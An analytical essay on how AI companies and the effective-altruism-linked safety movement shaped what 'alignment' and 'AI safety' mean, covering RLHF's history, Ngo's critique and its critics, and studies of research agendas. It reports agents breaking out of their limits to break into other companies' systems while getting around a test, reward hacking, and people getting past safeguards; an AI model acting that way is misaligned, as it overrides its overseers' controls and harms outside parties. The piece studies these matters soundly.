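- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.
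- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for a clean floor by hiding the dirt.
- Scalable oversight: its owner cannot check everything it does.
- Safe exploration: it has to try new methods without trying a wet mop on a power socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean offices and now has to clean a factory.

Roytburg and Miller connect the first three problems to the older fears. They relate side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and oversight to the supervision of a superintelligence. But researchers could now run experiments on these problems. The list leaves out the harm an AI system does when it works as intended, such as when hiring software favours men because the employer wants it to.

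One of the co-authors, Paul Christiano, argued for "prosaic" alignment at about the time he was finishing a doctorate in learning theory. *What just happened?*, a history of the period by the former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo (2026), quotes his idea of an advanced AI that "doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". People might build it simply by enlarging the neural networks they already had. Christiano was answering those who said that nobody could do useful work before knowing what powerful AI would look like, and those who thought a system of this kind would probably be impossible to align. If he was right, safety researchers could start work at once on the methods that companies were already using. Alignment, defined this way, no longer required a new theory of intelligence, and researchers gained a reason to work at an AI company. Christiano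 joined OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017, came to run its language model alignment team, and later moved to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit (Filan 2021).

In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A person compares two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. In the usual version, if *d* is A's score minus B's,

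probability that the person picks A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A scores 2 points more. The developer then adjusts the main model until its answers score highly.

People's values have to reach the model as choices between answers. A harm that affects somebody else or builds up over months changes the score only if the person comparing the answers thinks of it. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use "preferences" instead. To build the sample, they chose four highly cited papers as canonical, all written by company researchers, and collected others that cite them. The sample can therefore show what the companies' followers believe, but not what share of the field follows them.

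The other three papers came out in 2021 and 2022. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic, and in its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Amanda Askell and colleagues proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A few months later, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that they had trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Anthropic then used RLHF to train its own assistant. Alignment now included usefulness to the customer and good manners. According to Ngo, Anthropic's main examples of harmful behaviour were things like gender bias and calling mentally ill people "crazy". People could now explain what alignment meant without referring to superintelligence. Smart and colleagues cite another group's description of "alignment" as an empty signifier,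 a word that people fill with whatever they hope for.

This history doesn't fit the displacement argument very well, since here a developer included avoiding bias in its definition of alignment. But this kind of training can prevent a chatbot from writing a biased sentence much more easily than it can prevent an employer who uses the chatbot from making a biased decision.

### A community with its own forums, prizes and donors

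*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) attributes the field's priorities to the community that produced them. Ahmed and colleagues write that since the early 2000s, people interested in effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible), longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly) and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of the community's practices: web forums and career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions.

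They begin with an imaginary student who wants to do something about AI ethics. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people debate how AI will shape humanity's future. Persuaded, she takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Nobody at the company has to tell her which harms matter most, because she already has her priorities. Donors strengthen the effect. In 2022 a fund linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave large sums to people and projects in this community. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt that year, but the community carried on.

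The timing supports Ahmed and colleagues. Ngo writes that Shane Legg posted on LessWrong, one of the community's main forums, and gave talks on the dangers of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the movement's writings inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. The movement also reached governments without going through the companies. According to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), campaigning in 2015 helped set the terms of debate about safe and beneficial AI, and those terms later appeared in national strategies.

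The movement may also be the source of the field's narrow focus. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that defining AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. Ahmed and colleagues, quoted by Smart and colleagues, say that the community's proposals have "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and ignore work outside its own disciplines. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also credits them with observing that the community's members rely heavily on trust and reputation, which can protect shared mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a similar point about the field, which developed largely outside universities and lost some of their strengths along with their drawbacks.

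This community isn't the only insular one, however. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics for how far each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Many of those papers may have had no reason to mention the other field, but among the few that did, ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to attack it.

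Ahmed and colleagues describe a culture, but their description can't show what the companies would have studied without that culture. A developer with no ties to the movement would still have wanted chatbots that follow instructions. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the editors of the journal issue in which Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared. The editors blame "a small cohort of industrialists" for the limits on what computer scientists can say. Their explanation is compatible with Ahmed and colleagues' only if the community and the industrialists wanted much the same thing, or if one of them changed the other.

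### Ngo's account from inside the companies

Ngo thinks the community and the companies changed each other. He joined DeepMind in 2018, left in 2020, and went to OpenAI in 2021. Alignment researchers originally justified their work by saying it would advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do). In his view, they let this standard erode until "alignment research" covered much of the work that made AI more capable, and he now thinks the term is too corrupted to be worth saving.

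Ngo's account of OpenAI starts with three proposals from about 2018 for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Christiano wanted to combine many AIs that imitate people into a stronger system that stays safe. Geoffrey Irving wanted AIs to debate each other before a human judge, and Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, wanted AI to help people evaluate AI. Ngo says the engineering soon lost its connection with these ideas. Christiano's theory relied on imitation being safe, for example, but the papers added RLHF because it performed better. Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI, led the scaling up to GPT-3. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences".

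Ngo's most telling example is WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. He remembers John Schulman, who worked on it, presenting it as an alignment project, roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest. This argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". A commenter who was at OpenAI at the time recalls telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously bad, but such objections stayed inside the company.

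At DeepMind, Legg had founded one team for the safety of advanced AI and another, which some staff nicknamed the "danger team", to build it. The company gave little attention to language models until Irving arrived from OpenAI. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The title of the Sparrow paper refers to improving the "alignment of dialogue agents". Ngo says the work was important for Google's Gemini. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

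Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than reinforcement learning. Ngo replies that anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF, and he takes this as evidence of insincerity. The evidence is rather weak, because someone could consistently fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error but accept a model that mostly imitates human text and gets a little reinforcement learning at the end.

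Anthropic is the clearest case. It wrote in its first paper that earlier researchers had lacked capable general-purpose AI to study, and that it was now time to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo reads this as Anthropic inventing language assistants to have something to align. He also objects to "harmless". Anthropic's paper on attacking its own models opens with six kinds of harm, and he counts three as ideological: social bias, toxic or offensive output, and extremist texts. Researchers who study discrimination would call social bias a central harm and, unlike Ngo, complain that developers leave it out of safety.

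### Why so few people objected

Ngo puts part of the blame on a style of argument. To show that a project helps alignment more than capabilities, a researcher has to compare the world with one in which the project never happened, which nobody can observe. His main example is the "overhang" argument, which holds that if researchers delay building large models while chips keep improving, whoever finally builds them can advance very suddenly, so progress now makes later and more dangerous progress slower. Ngo says that people applied this argument to whichever kind of progress they were working on and assumed that some other bottleneck would slow things down later. Altman also used the argument, giving the growing supply of hardware as a reason to hurry. Ngo stopped believing him on hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would increase that supply.

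A commenter defends a narrower version of the argument. If AI reaches a given level of capability earlier, fewer chips exist at that point, so progress from there is slower, even though everything happens sooner. That seems right unless early success attracts enough investment in chips to end the shortage, as the commenter partly concedes.

Ngo puts the rest of the blame on fear. He says members of the community, himself included, were afraid to criticise powerful people in public and had a norm of assuming good faith. When he reread Adam Shimi's post discussing the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, he found that he had cast his strongest available vote against it. He thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI, which, like US Steel in Gary, had influence without having to ask for anything.

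DeepMind had something closer to a rule. A commenter who worked in its communications and policy department from 2018 says that staff monitored all outside communication for risks to the company's reputation. According to the commenter, they guided researchers who were asked about existential risk to answer with something like "It's not useful to engage in that kind of alarmism" and then move on to health or the climate. The commenter says changing this took months of internal lobbying, and blames middle managers who didn't understand the technology, not the people at the top. If the story is accurate, it meets two of the tests for agenda power, because there was a rule and some people wanted the issue raised. But DeepMind discouraged talk of catastrophe, and if the displacement argument were right, we would expect developers to promote it.

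Jan Kulveit, a member of a research group in Prague, adds a reason that doesn't depend on fear. In early 2023 his group discussed several ideas for making language models more capable, such as letting them write out their reasoning, and decided to publish none of them. The group got almost no credit for this, and for some time it struggled to keep staff and raise money. A group that had published would probably have grown. Over the years, a field that works like this gains more and more people who found reasons to go ahead, even if nobody changes their mind.

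### What Ngo's critics say

Sam Marks, who leads the Anthropic team that works on scalable oversight, wrote the most substantial reply to Ngo. He agrees that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, and that he ought to change course if those choices made things worse. But he doesn't think Ngo has shown that they did. Many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults, so almost any real progress on alignment will also make the products easier to sell. Current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and people can monitor their written reasoning. Marks thinks alignment research may deserve some of the credit.

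Another commenter asks what Ngo is comparing the movement with. The charge is serious if the movement made alignment worse than it would have been with no movement at all, but if it only did less good than a movement that refused all work on capabilities, the same is true of nearly everyone. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* had already objected to Ngo's general theory that activists tend to bring about the opposite of their aims, arguing that ordinary failure explains most of his cases. Ngo concedes that he doesn't feel able to show that the harms outweighed the benefits, and he rests his case on how people reasoned. He also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an important paper on scaling, after readers pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed it for about six months.

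These concessions weaken his case against the researchers more than they weaken his history of the word. A co-author of *Safetywashing*, a paper on how people measure safety, reported in the same comments that scores on about half the safety benchmarks they tested rose closely with general capability. These included benchmarks for alignment with human preferences. A company can therefore improve its record on alignment by building a more capable model. Marks would say that alignment and capability are hard to separate in practice, and perhaps they are. But then an outsider can no longer tell from the word "alignment" which harms a company is working to prevent.

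### RLHF as a test case

Christiano (2023) explains and defends his decision to work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published in January, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argues that the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI rely on people evaluating what it does, so somebody had to get the basic version working before improving on it. He doesn't think all RLHF research is good for alignment, and he rejects any vague association between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment. He responds to the charge that he sped up the race by saying that he thinks RLHF made little commercial difference, because training a model to imitate good dialogues would have worked nearly as well. He adds that if avoiding RLHF had slowed progress, it would have created an overhang.

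The last two arguments are consistent, since the second is a fallback for readers who reject the first. But together they leave hardly any outcome that could count against the work. By these arguments, RLHF did no harm if it didn't speed up AI, and used up an overhang if it did.

A commenter on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found the commercial claim baffling. The commenter wrote that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. Another commenter answered that Schulman's team would have built RLHF, or something equally good, without the alignment researchers' help.

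Ngo sides with the critics and cites a result from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, about 135 times as many. If RLHF can make up for such a gap in size, it is hard to believe that it made little commercial difference.

How far the result counts against Christiano depends on which version of GPT-3 OpenAI used. OpenAI wrote only "GPT-3", but Ngo adds in brackets that this model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of good answers. If so, the comparison comes close to the one Christiano was talking about. If it was plain GPT-3, the comparison is weak evidence about his claim, because InstructGPT had learned from example answers as well as from RLHF, and the examples might account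 for most of the difference. Beth Barnes, another researcher, also objected that OpenAI had trained the small model to please labellers and then had labellers judge it. Ngo at first said that this hardly affected his point, but later allowed that it could greatly reduce the difference.

The result also doesn't show why OpenAI called this work alignment. A company that sells a chatbot wants it to do what customers ask, and a researcher trying to make AI follow human intentions wants the same thing as a first step. Both would have run this experiment and been pleased with the outcome. The label was accurate if alignment means doing what users intend, but it also gave a product improvement some of the moral weight of preventing extinction.

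Evidence about motive has to come from choices where the two aims conflict, and for Christiano that evidence is mixed. Ngo believes that Christiano opposed scaling up GPT-2 inside OpenAI, and Christiano later left for a small organisation that does theoretical work. But Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years there, and says that the first version of the 2023 defence did not mention ChatGPT.

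Yudkowsky praised a later OpenAI paper that used RLHF to train models to summarise text. He said he was pleased that the researchers had realised the method would break down if pushed too far and had measured when. A team that cared only about the product would have had less reason to publish that. Ngo called this a useful surprise and said it might move him towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

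### Influence in both directions

In this history the movement's ideas came first, whereas one would expect them to start with the companies if the companies simply controlled the agenda. These ideas gave some founders a reason to build AI, brought in many of the early safety staff, and made it respectable for people worried about AI to work at a developer. The companies then had the models, the salaries and the customers, and these affected which of the movement's problems people worked on.

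This selection can happen without instructions from management. One of Ngo's commenters points out that companies are motivated to solve problems that are easy to see. A company soon loses customers if its chatbot ignores instructions, but a tendency to deceive that would appear only in a much more capable system loses it no money yet, so it can postpone work on that problem. It can also postpone work on harms to people who aren't customers. The commenter was arguing about extinction, but the reasoning applies equally well to a job applicant rejected by a biased program.

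Researchers' sincerity is therefore weak evidence that the companies haven't influenced them. A researcher who believes that RLHF is a step towards safe superintelligence will spread the companies' meaning of "alignment" more convincingly than a press officer could. But the movement view does weaken the evidence against the companies. When a developer's employee and an independent researcher list the same dangers, the employee may have got the list from the developer, or both may have got it from the same forum ten years earlier.

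People who have left OpenAI come closest to the test that Lukes proposed. Ngo now says that prestige was a large part of why he joined, and he wants to abandon the term "alignment research". Christiano also left, then returned in September 2026 to join the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. A commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* wrote that the most important lesson of the past decade was how the companies had captured "AI safety". But Christiano says he already held the views behind his work on RLHF in 2015, two years before he joined OpenAI. If that is right, his time there can't be the source of his beliefs about alignment.

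## The view that the agenda follows expertise and real risk

If Christiano held his views on alignment before he joined OpenAI, he and others may have pressed them simply because they understood AI and were right about its dangers. Developers and their defenders would explain most of the agenda this way. They argue that the main concerns are older than the companies, that some research needs the most capable models, and that failures people predicted years ago have since happened. They add that companies publish findings that embarrass them, and that developers disagree too much to set an agenda together. Critics who suspect agenda power have a reply to each argument, some much better than others.

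### Concerns older than the companies

Wiener warned about machines in 1960, so no present-day developer invented the fear of losing control of them. The campaign to slow AI down also began outside the companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres led it before company founders and chief scientists took it up.

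Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, became interested in AI safety about ten years ago. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that people found this "really weird" at the time. The organisation thought a small probability of a very large outcome justified the attention. Donors who wanted only to please the technology industry would probably have chosen a more conventional cause.

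The trouble with this argument is that other concerns are old too. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces both AI safety and AI ethics to technology ethics, the social study of technology and safety engineering. A developer that inherits several old concerns can still choose which to write into its rules.

The distinction between power and luck helps show how much the age of a concern proves. *Power and Luck* describes the political philosopher Brian Barry's version, in which both contribute to an actor's chance of getting the outcome it wants. Suppose a developer wants loss of control to top the agenda, and the chance that it does is 60% without the developer and 75% with it. Luck then accounts for 60 percentage points and power for 15. The concern's long history is good evidence that the developer's luck is high, but no evidence that its power is zero.

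### Research that needs the most capable models

In February 2026 OpenAI announced a grant to a British government fund for independent alignment research. In the announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI claims to be in a "unique position" to do research that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power, but acknowledges that companies have no such advantage in many other useful kinds of research. It wants outsiders to work on theory and on ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans, partly in case today's main methods stop working as AI advances.

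This division of labour makes some sense. Someone who wants to know whether a new model hides its abilities during tests needs access to the model, and perhaps to a version that isn't public. Many outsiders agree that companies have something to offer. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, and they report that the value of the industry's research talent and its data on how people use AI is hard to overstate. But several interviewees doubted that company research is neutral. One, a manager at a non-profit, pointed out that companies have a commercial reason to make their models look robust.

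But if the agenda followed access, companies should also have led the research on harm from dependence on chatbots, because they hold the usage records needed to study it. Bo and colleagues write that until very recently Anthropic, Google and OpenAI concentrated more on what models can do and how they behave than on how real users engage with them. They cite only four company papers for this, which is weak evidence for a claim about three large research programmes.

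Their survey also gives some idea of what an agenda that followed expertise would look like. They asked participants to rate four scenarios for imminence and for risk, meaning likelihood multiplied by severity. Participants rated human extinction and biased decisions as the higher risks, and biased decisions and the erosion of people's skills as more imminent. Technical researchers thought the scenarios were about as serious as the other participants did.

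Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through one conference, about 71% of their participants worked in universities, and they acknowledge that they had too few people from industry. Still, their findings cast some doubt on the view that expertise alone explains why most company safety frameworks have a threshold for loss of control and none for discrimination.

### Predictions that came true

For years, sceptics could say that no data supported fears about advanced AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote that estimating the probability of such risks was "not meaningful" because nobody had past data to calibrate the predictions.

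In 2026, agents from more than one developer exceeded their limits and broke into other companies' systems, and OpenAI later published reports of further cases. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) describes the first disclosure as a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned of such incidents for years. Berger told Smith that his organisation's early bets on AI safety had "aged really well".

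Berger has a point. The agents were trying to do well on a test by getting around it, which is close to what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called reward hacking in 2016. But the forecasters did not get everything right. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that he had expected some agents to inform on the others, and none did. Berger is also judging his own organisation's funding choices. It funds Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate.

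Critics can accept all of this and reply that other people's predictions came true too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda by scientists and officials from 13 countries, chatbots have played a part in suicides, and incidents involving fake sexual images have greatly increased. Discrimination by software has been documented for even longer. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford research centre, nevertheless called action against it "a solution in search of a problem", in a passage that *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also quotes. So people have demanded more evidence in response to warnings about both kinds of harm, and in both cases that demand looks worse in hindsight.

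Evidence that a danger is real doesn't show how it should rank against other dangers. Franzen (2026) wrote *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* two weeks after Coxon's resignation and knew about the staff warnings. He still worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others.

### Does one risk crowd out another?

A real risk can take attention from other real risks. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI was already doing harm. *Big bang, low bar* disputes that demand. For a long time nobody tested whether talk of doomsday took attention from other risks.

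*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in a single newspaper style, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

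The items about extinction strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

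This is good evidence against one version of the displacement argument, in which frightening stories make the public forget about bias. It doesn't address the version that Crenson's work suggests, because he studied which problems political leaders took up. A person can worry about both extinction and unfair hiring, but a legislative committee has time for a limited number of hearings, and a conference has a limited number of places. Hoes and Gilardi also measured the effect of five short items, whereas the argument over AI has gone on for years.

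### Findings that embarrass the companies

Companies often publicise their own failures, which a developer managing the agenda purely for its own benefit would presumably not do. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists several disclosures from September 2026 alone, including Anthropic's report that people had repeatedly got past its safeguards for purposes such as misinformation and mass surveillance. The same month, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

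Some critics regard all this as advertising. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that when OpenAI says its models are dangerous, investors hear that they are powerful. But advertising is meant to earn more than it costs, and NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI was delaying its stock-market listing when the two chief executives made their appeal. Companies delay share sales for many reasons, but it doesn't look as if OpenAI was using fear to make money. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate talk that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking". He is probably right, but as *Lukes on power* (2010) points out, Bachrach and Baratz counted barriers to public debate as power even if people created them unconsciously.

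The critics' case is stronger on what companies disclose and when. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, stopped it and told the police before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests. OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret after that. Google announced in September that its models had broken into three companies' systems in May. NPR reports that outside researchers found the July attack to be larger and more severe than OpenAI had first suggested, and found other incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and did not disclose.

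Most of the disclosures concern agents that escape control or people who misuse a model, which company frameworks already cover. These disclosures show that developers will publish embarrassing findings about problems already on the agenda. To show that developers don't protect themselves by keeping other harms off the agenda, a defender of this view would need equally damaging company reports on those harms, such as customers using a model to make biased decisions.

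### Rivals who seldom agree

Developers compete for customers and staff, and they have backed opposite sides in disputes over bills and elections. This is a serious objection to treating them as one agenda setter with a monopoly on proposals. Extending the agenda-setter model shows how much a second proposer changes the outcome.

In the earlier example, a legislator wants a rule of strictness 6, has no rule to fall back on, and accepts the 2 that a developer wants. In a variation of that example, a second developer also makes proposals, and the legislator chooses the text closest to 6.

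- If the second developer wants a 9, the two outbid each other. A proposal of 3.5 beats 9, then 8 beats 3.5, then 4.5 beats 8, and the offers close in on 6.
- If the second developer wants a 3, it proposes 3 and wins. The first could beat this only with a stricter text, which it would like even less.

A legislator gets what she wants from competition between developers when they want opposing rules, but she gets very little when both want a weak one. If neither developer wants to discuss liability, neither will propose text on it, even if they disagree about everything else.

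The best recent example of rivals acting together is "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development deliberately. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors the industry, told Nolan that such strong agreement among bitter rivals was a warning that people should heed. This is a better form of the defenders' argument, since a danger is more likely to be real if people who agree on little else all see it.

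The statement is also what one would expect from signatories with a shared interest. Axios reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause now, only the option of one later. The AI Daily Brief describes a complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves.

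The signatories answered that a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. This is reasonable, and it explains why rivals might sincerely want a common rule. But it concerns one danger, AI systems that design their successors faster than people can follow. It gives no reason to expect that rivals would also agree to raise a subject over which they could all be sued.

### An agenda that a wider group wrote

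If developers' influence explained the agenda, a group with few developers in it should produce a different one. The Singapore government organised a meeting with few developers in May 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed in July. It lists 94 contributors besides the committee and the writing staff. Ten of them, about 11%, work for companies that train large models, with four from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and six from Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. The 14-member steering committee includes one person from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that large developers founded.

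The document sets out seven areas for policymakers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety and sexual images, mental health, AI agents in the economy, open models, and loss of control. These overlap heavily with company frameworks, as the defenders would predict, but they also cover more, and developers are unlikely to welcome some of it. The contributors want secure access for independent testers and shared reporting of incidents. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

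Discrimination has no area of its own, even here, partly because the contributors covered only technical research on general-purpose AI. That scope excludes research on policy and on single-purpose systems, such as a program that only ranks job applicants. These limits are hard to attribute to ten company employees. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, deserves as much attention as the developers, because four contributors and one member of the steering committee belong to it. Their involvement fits the view that a movement set the agenda somewhat better than it fits the view that companies did.

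A headcount doesn't always reveal influence, though. The organisers circulated drafts and looked for points of broad agreement, so a few determined objectors could have kept a topic out, as the habit of unanimity did in Springdale, although nothing in the published text shows that anyone objected. The Singapore Consensus also highlights research that competitors can cooperate on without giving up much, and a companion report on agents draws on the practices of leading developers.

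### Can anything refute the charge?

Defenders of this view complain that critics find fault with whatever a company does. Critics call it suppression when a company hides a failure and selective disclosure when it publishes one. They take a quarrel between rivals as a sign that both are keeping quiet about something else, but they also treat agreement as collusion. The charge of capture comes from opposite directions. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, again accused Amodei of using fear to capture regulation, while Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, blames corporate capture of research for obstructing action on the same dangers. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that tools presented as improving safety, privacy or fairness can also help companies avoid or change regulation, which is no doubt true, but also true of almost anything a company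 makes.

Political scientists had already made this complaint about nondecisions. In 1968 Merelman, in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, cited Karl Popper's requirement that a theory be open to refutation. Three years later Wolfinger examined the definition of a nondecision in Bachrach and Baratz's book on Baltimore and concluded that a decision-maker seemed to commit one every time he won. Bachrach and Baratz had counted conservative appointments to the city's boards, liberal majorities on its task forces, and even a business association's warm support for racial integration, because it widened the split between middle-class and militant black residents.

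The complaint is fair against anyone who treats every act by a developer as a sign of power. It has less force against a claim about a specific omission, because such a claim can fail any of the four tests for agenda power. Two omissions are specific enough to test. Most company frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, and OpenAI has said little publicly about how its agents also compromised part of its own systems. Kokotajlo and others told NPR that this compromise was "much more concerning" than the attack on Hugging Face.

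| Test | No threshold for discrimination | Thin account of the breach inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the omission | Yes: a threshold could delay a release | Yes: reputation and a planned share sale |
| Act or rule | Yes: developers write the frameworks | Yes: OpenAI decides what to publish |
| Someone wanted it raised | Yes: Lazar, Nelson and many others | Yes: outside researchers |
| The issue gets further elsewhere | Mixed | Partly: the Hugging Face attack looked worse after outsiders investigated |

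The claim about the breach holds up fairly well. OpenAI may have had a good reason to say little, since a full description could help attackers, and the tests can't rule this out. But the omission concerns facts about a harm that everyone in the debate already treats as a safety problem, so it is evidence of power over information more than of power over which harms count as safety problems.

The claim about discrimination easily meets the first three tests but then runs into difficulty. Discrimination gets no more attention in the Singapore Consensus than in most company frameworks, even though developers were a small minority of the participants, which counts against the claim. The survey by Bo and colleagues supports it, since biased decisions ranked beside extinction and even fewer of the people involved came from industry. Neither comparison is as closely matched as the one between Gary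 and East Chicago, because a company framework can delay a product, while research agendas and surveys bind nobody. A fairer comparison would be between papers by company researchers and papers by university researchers, since both groups submit to the same conferences.

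## What gets studied and cited

If developers keep certain harms off the safety agenda, we would expect university researchers, who have no AI product to protect, to study those harms more than company researchers do. If developers influence the agenda outside their own companies, we would expect other researchers to follow their lead. Publication records offer some evidence on both points. The comparison between universities and companies is imperfect, because researchers move between them and companies fund some university research.

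### Nine thousand papers

The most direct comparison is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It draws on 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex has no Anthropic papers and misses what companies publish only on their own websites, so the team added papers and research posts from the Anthropic and OpenAI sites. It left out system cards, the reports that companies issue about a new model.

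To find safety papers, the study first selected every paper whose title or abstract contained one of about two dozen words, such as "bias", "risk" or "alignment". An OpenAI language model then classified 1,178 of these as being about safety or reliability and assigned each to one of eight categories.

Many AI papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of its citations. Counted this way, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. Safety and reliability, as the study defined them, made up a larger share of the company papers (16%) than of the university papers (12%).

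### Alignment, testing and the missing work on bias

Company safety research is concentrated in two of the eight categories, alignment and testing, and both grew quickly. Most of it is pre-deployment research, which studies a model before release or in the laboratory. Post-deployment research, which studies how a released system affects people and institutions, stayed rare. For example, only four papers in the database dealt with how companies moderate and filter what their systems produce.

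Strauss and colleagues also report that company work on bias has declined, and they write that only academic researchers now give ethics and bias any attention. "Only" is probably too strong. Their chart of paper numbers omits any category with fewer than ten papers and would therefore miss a small company effort. Some company work clearly continues. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews half a decade of research on how companies handle such questions, and five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

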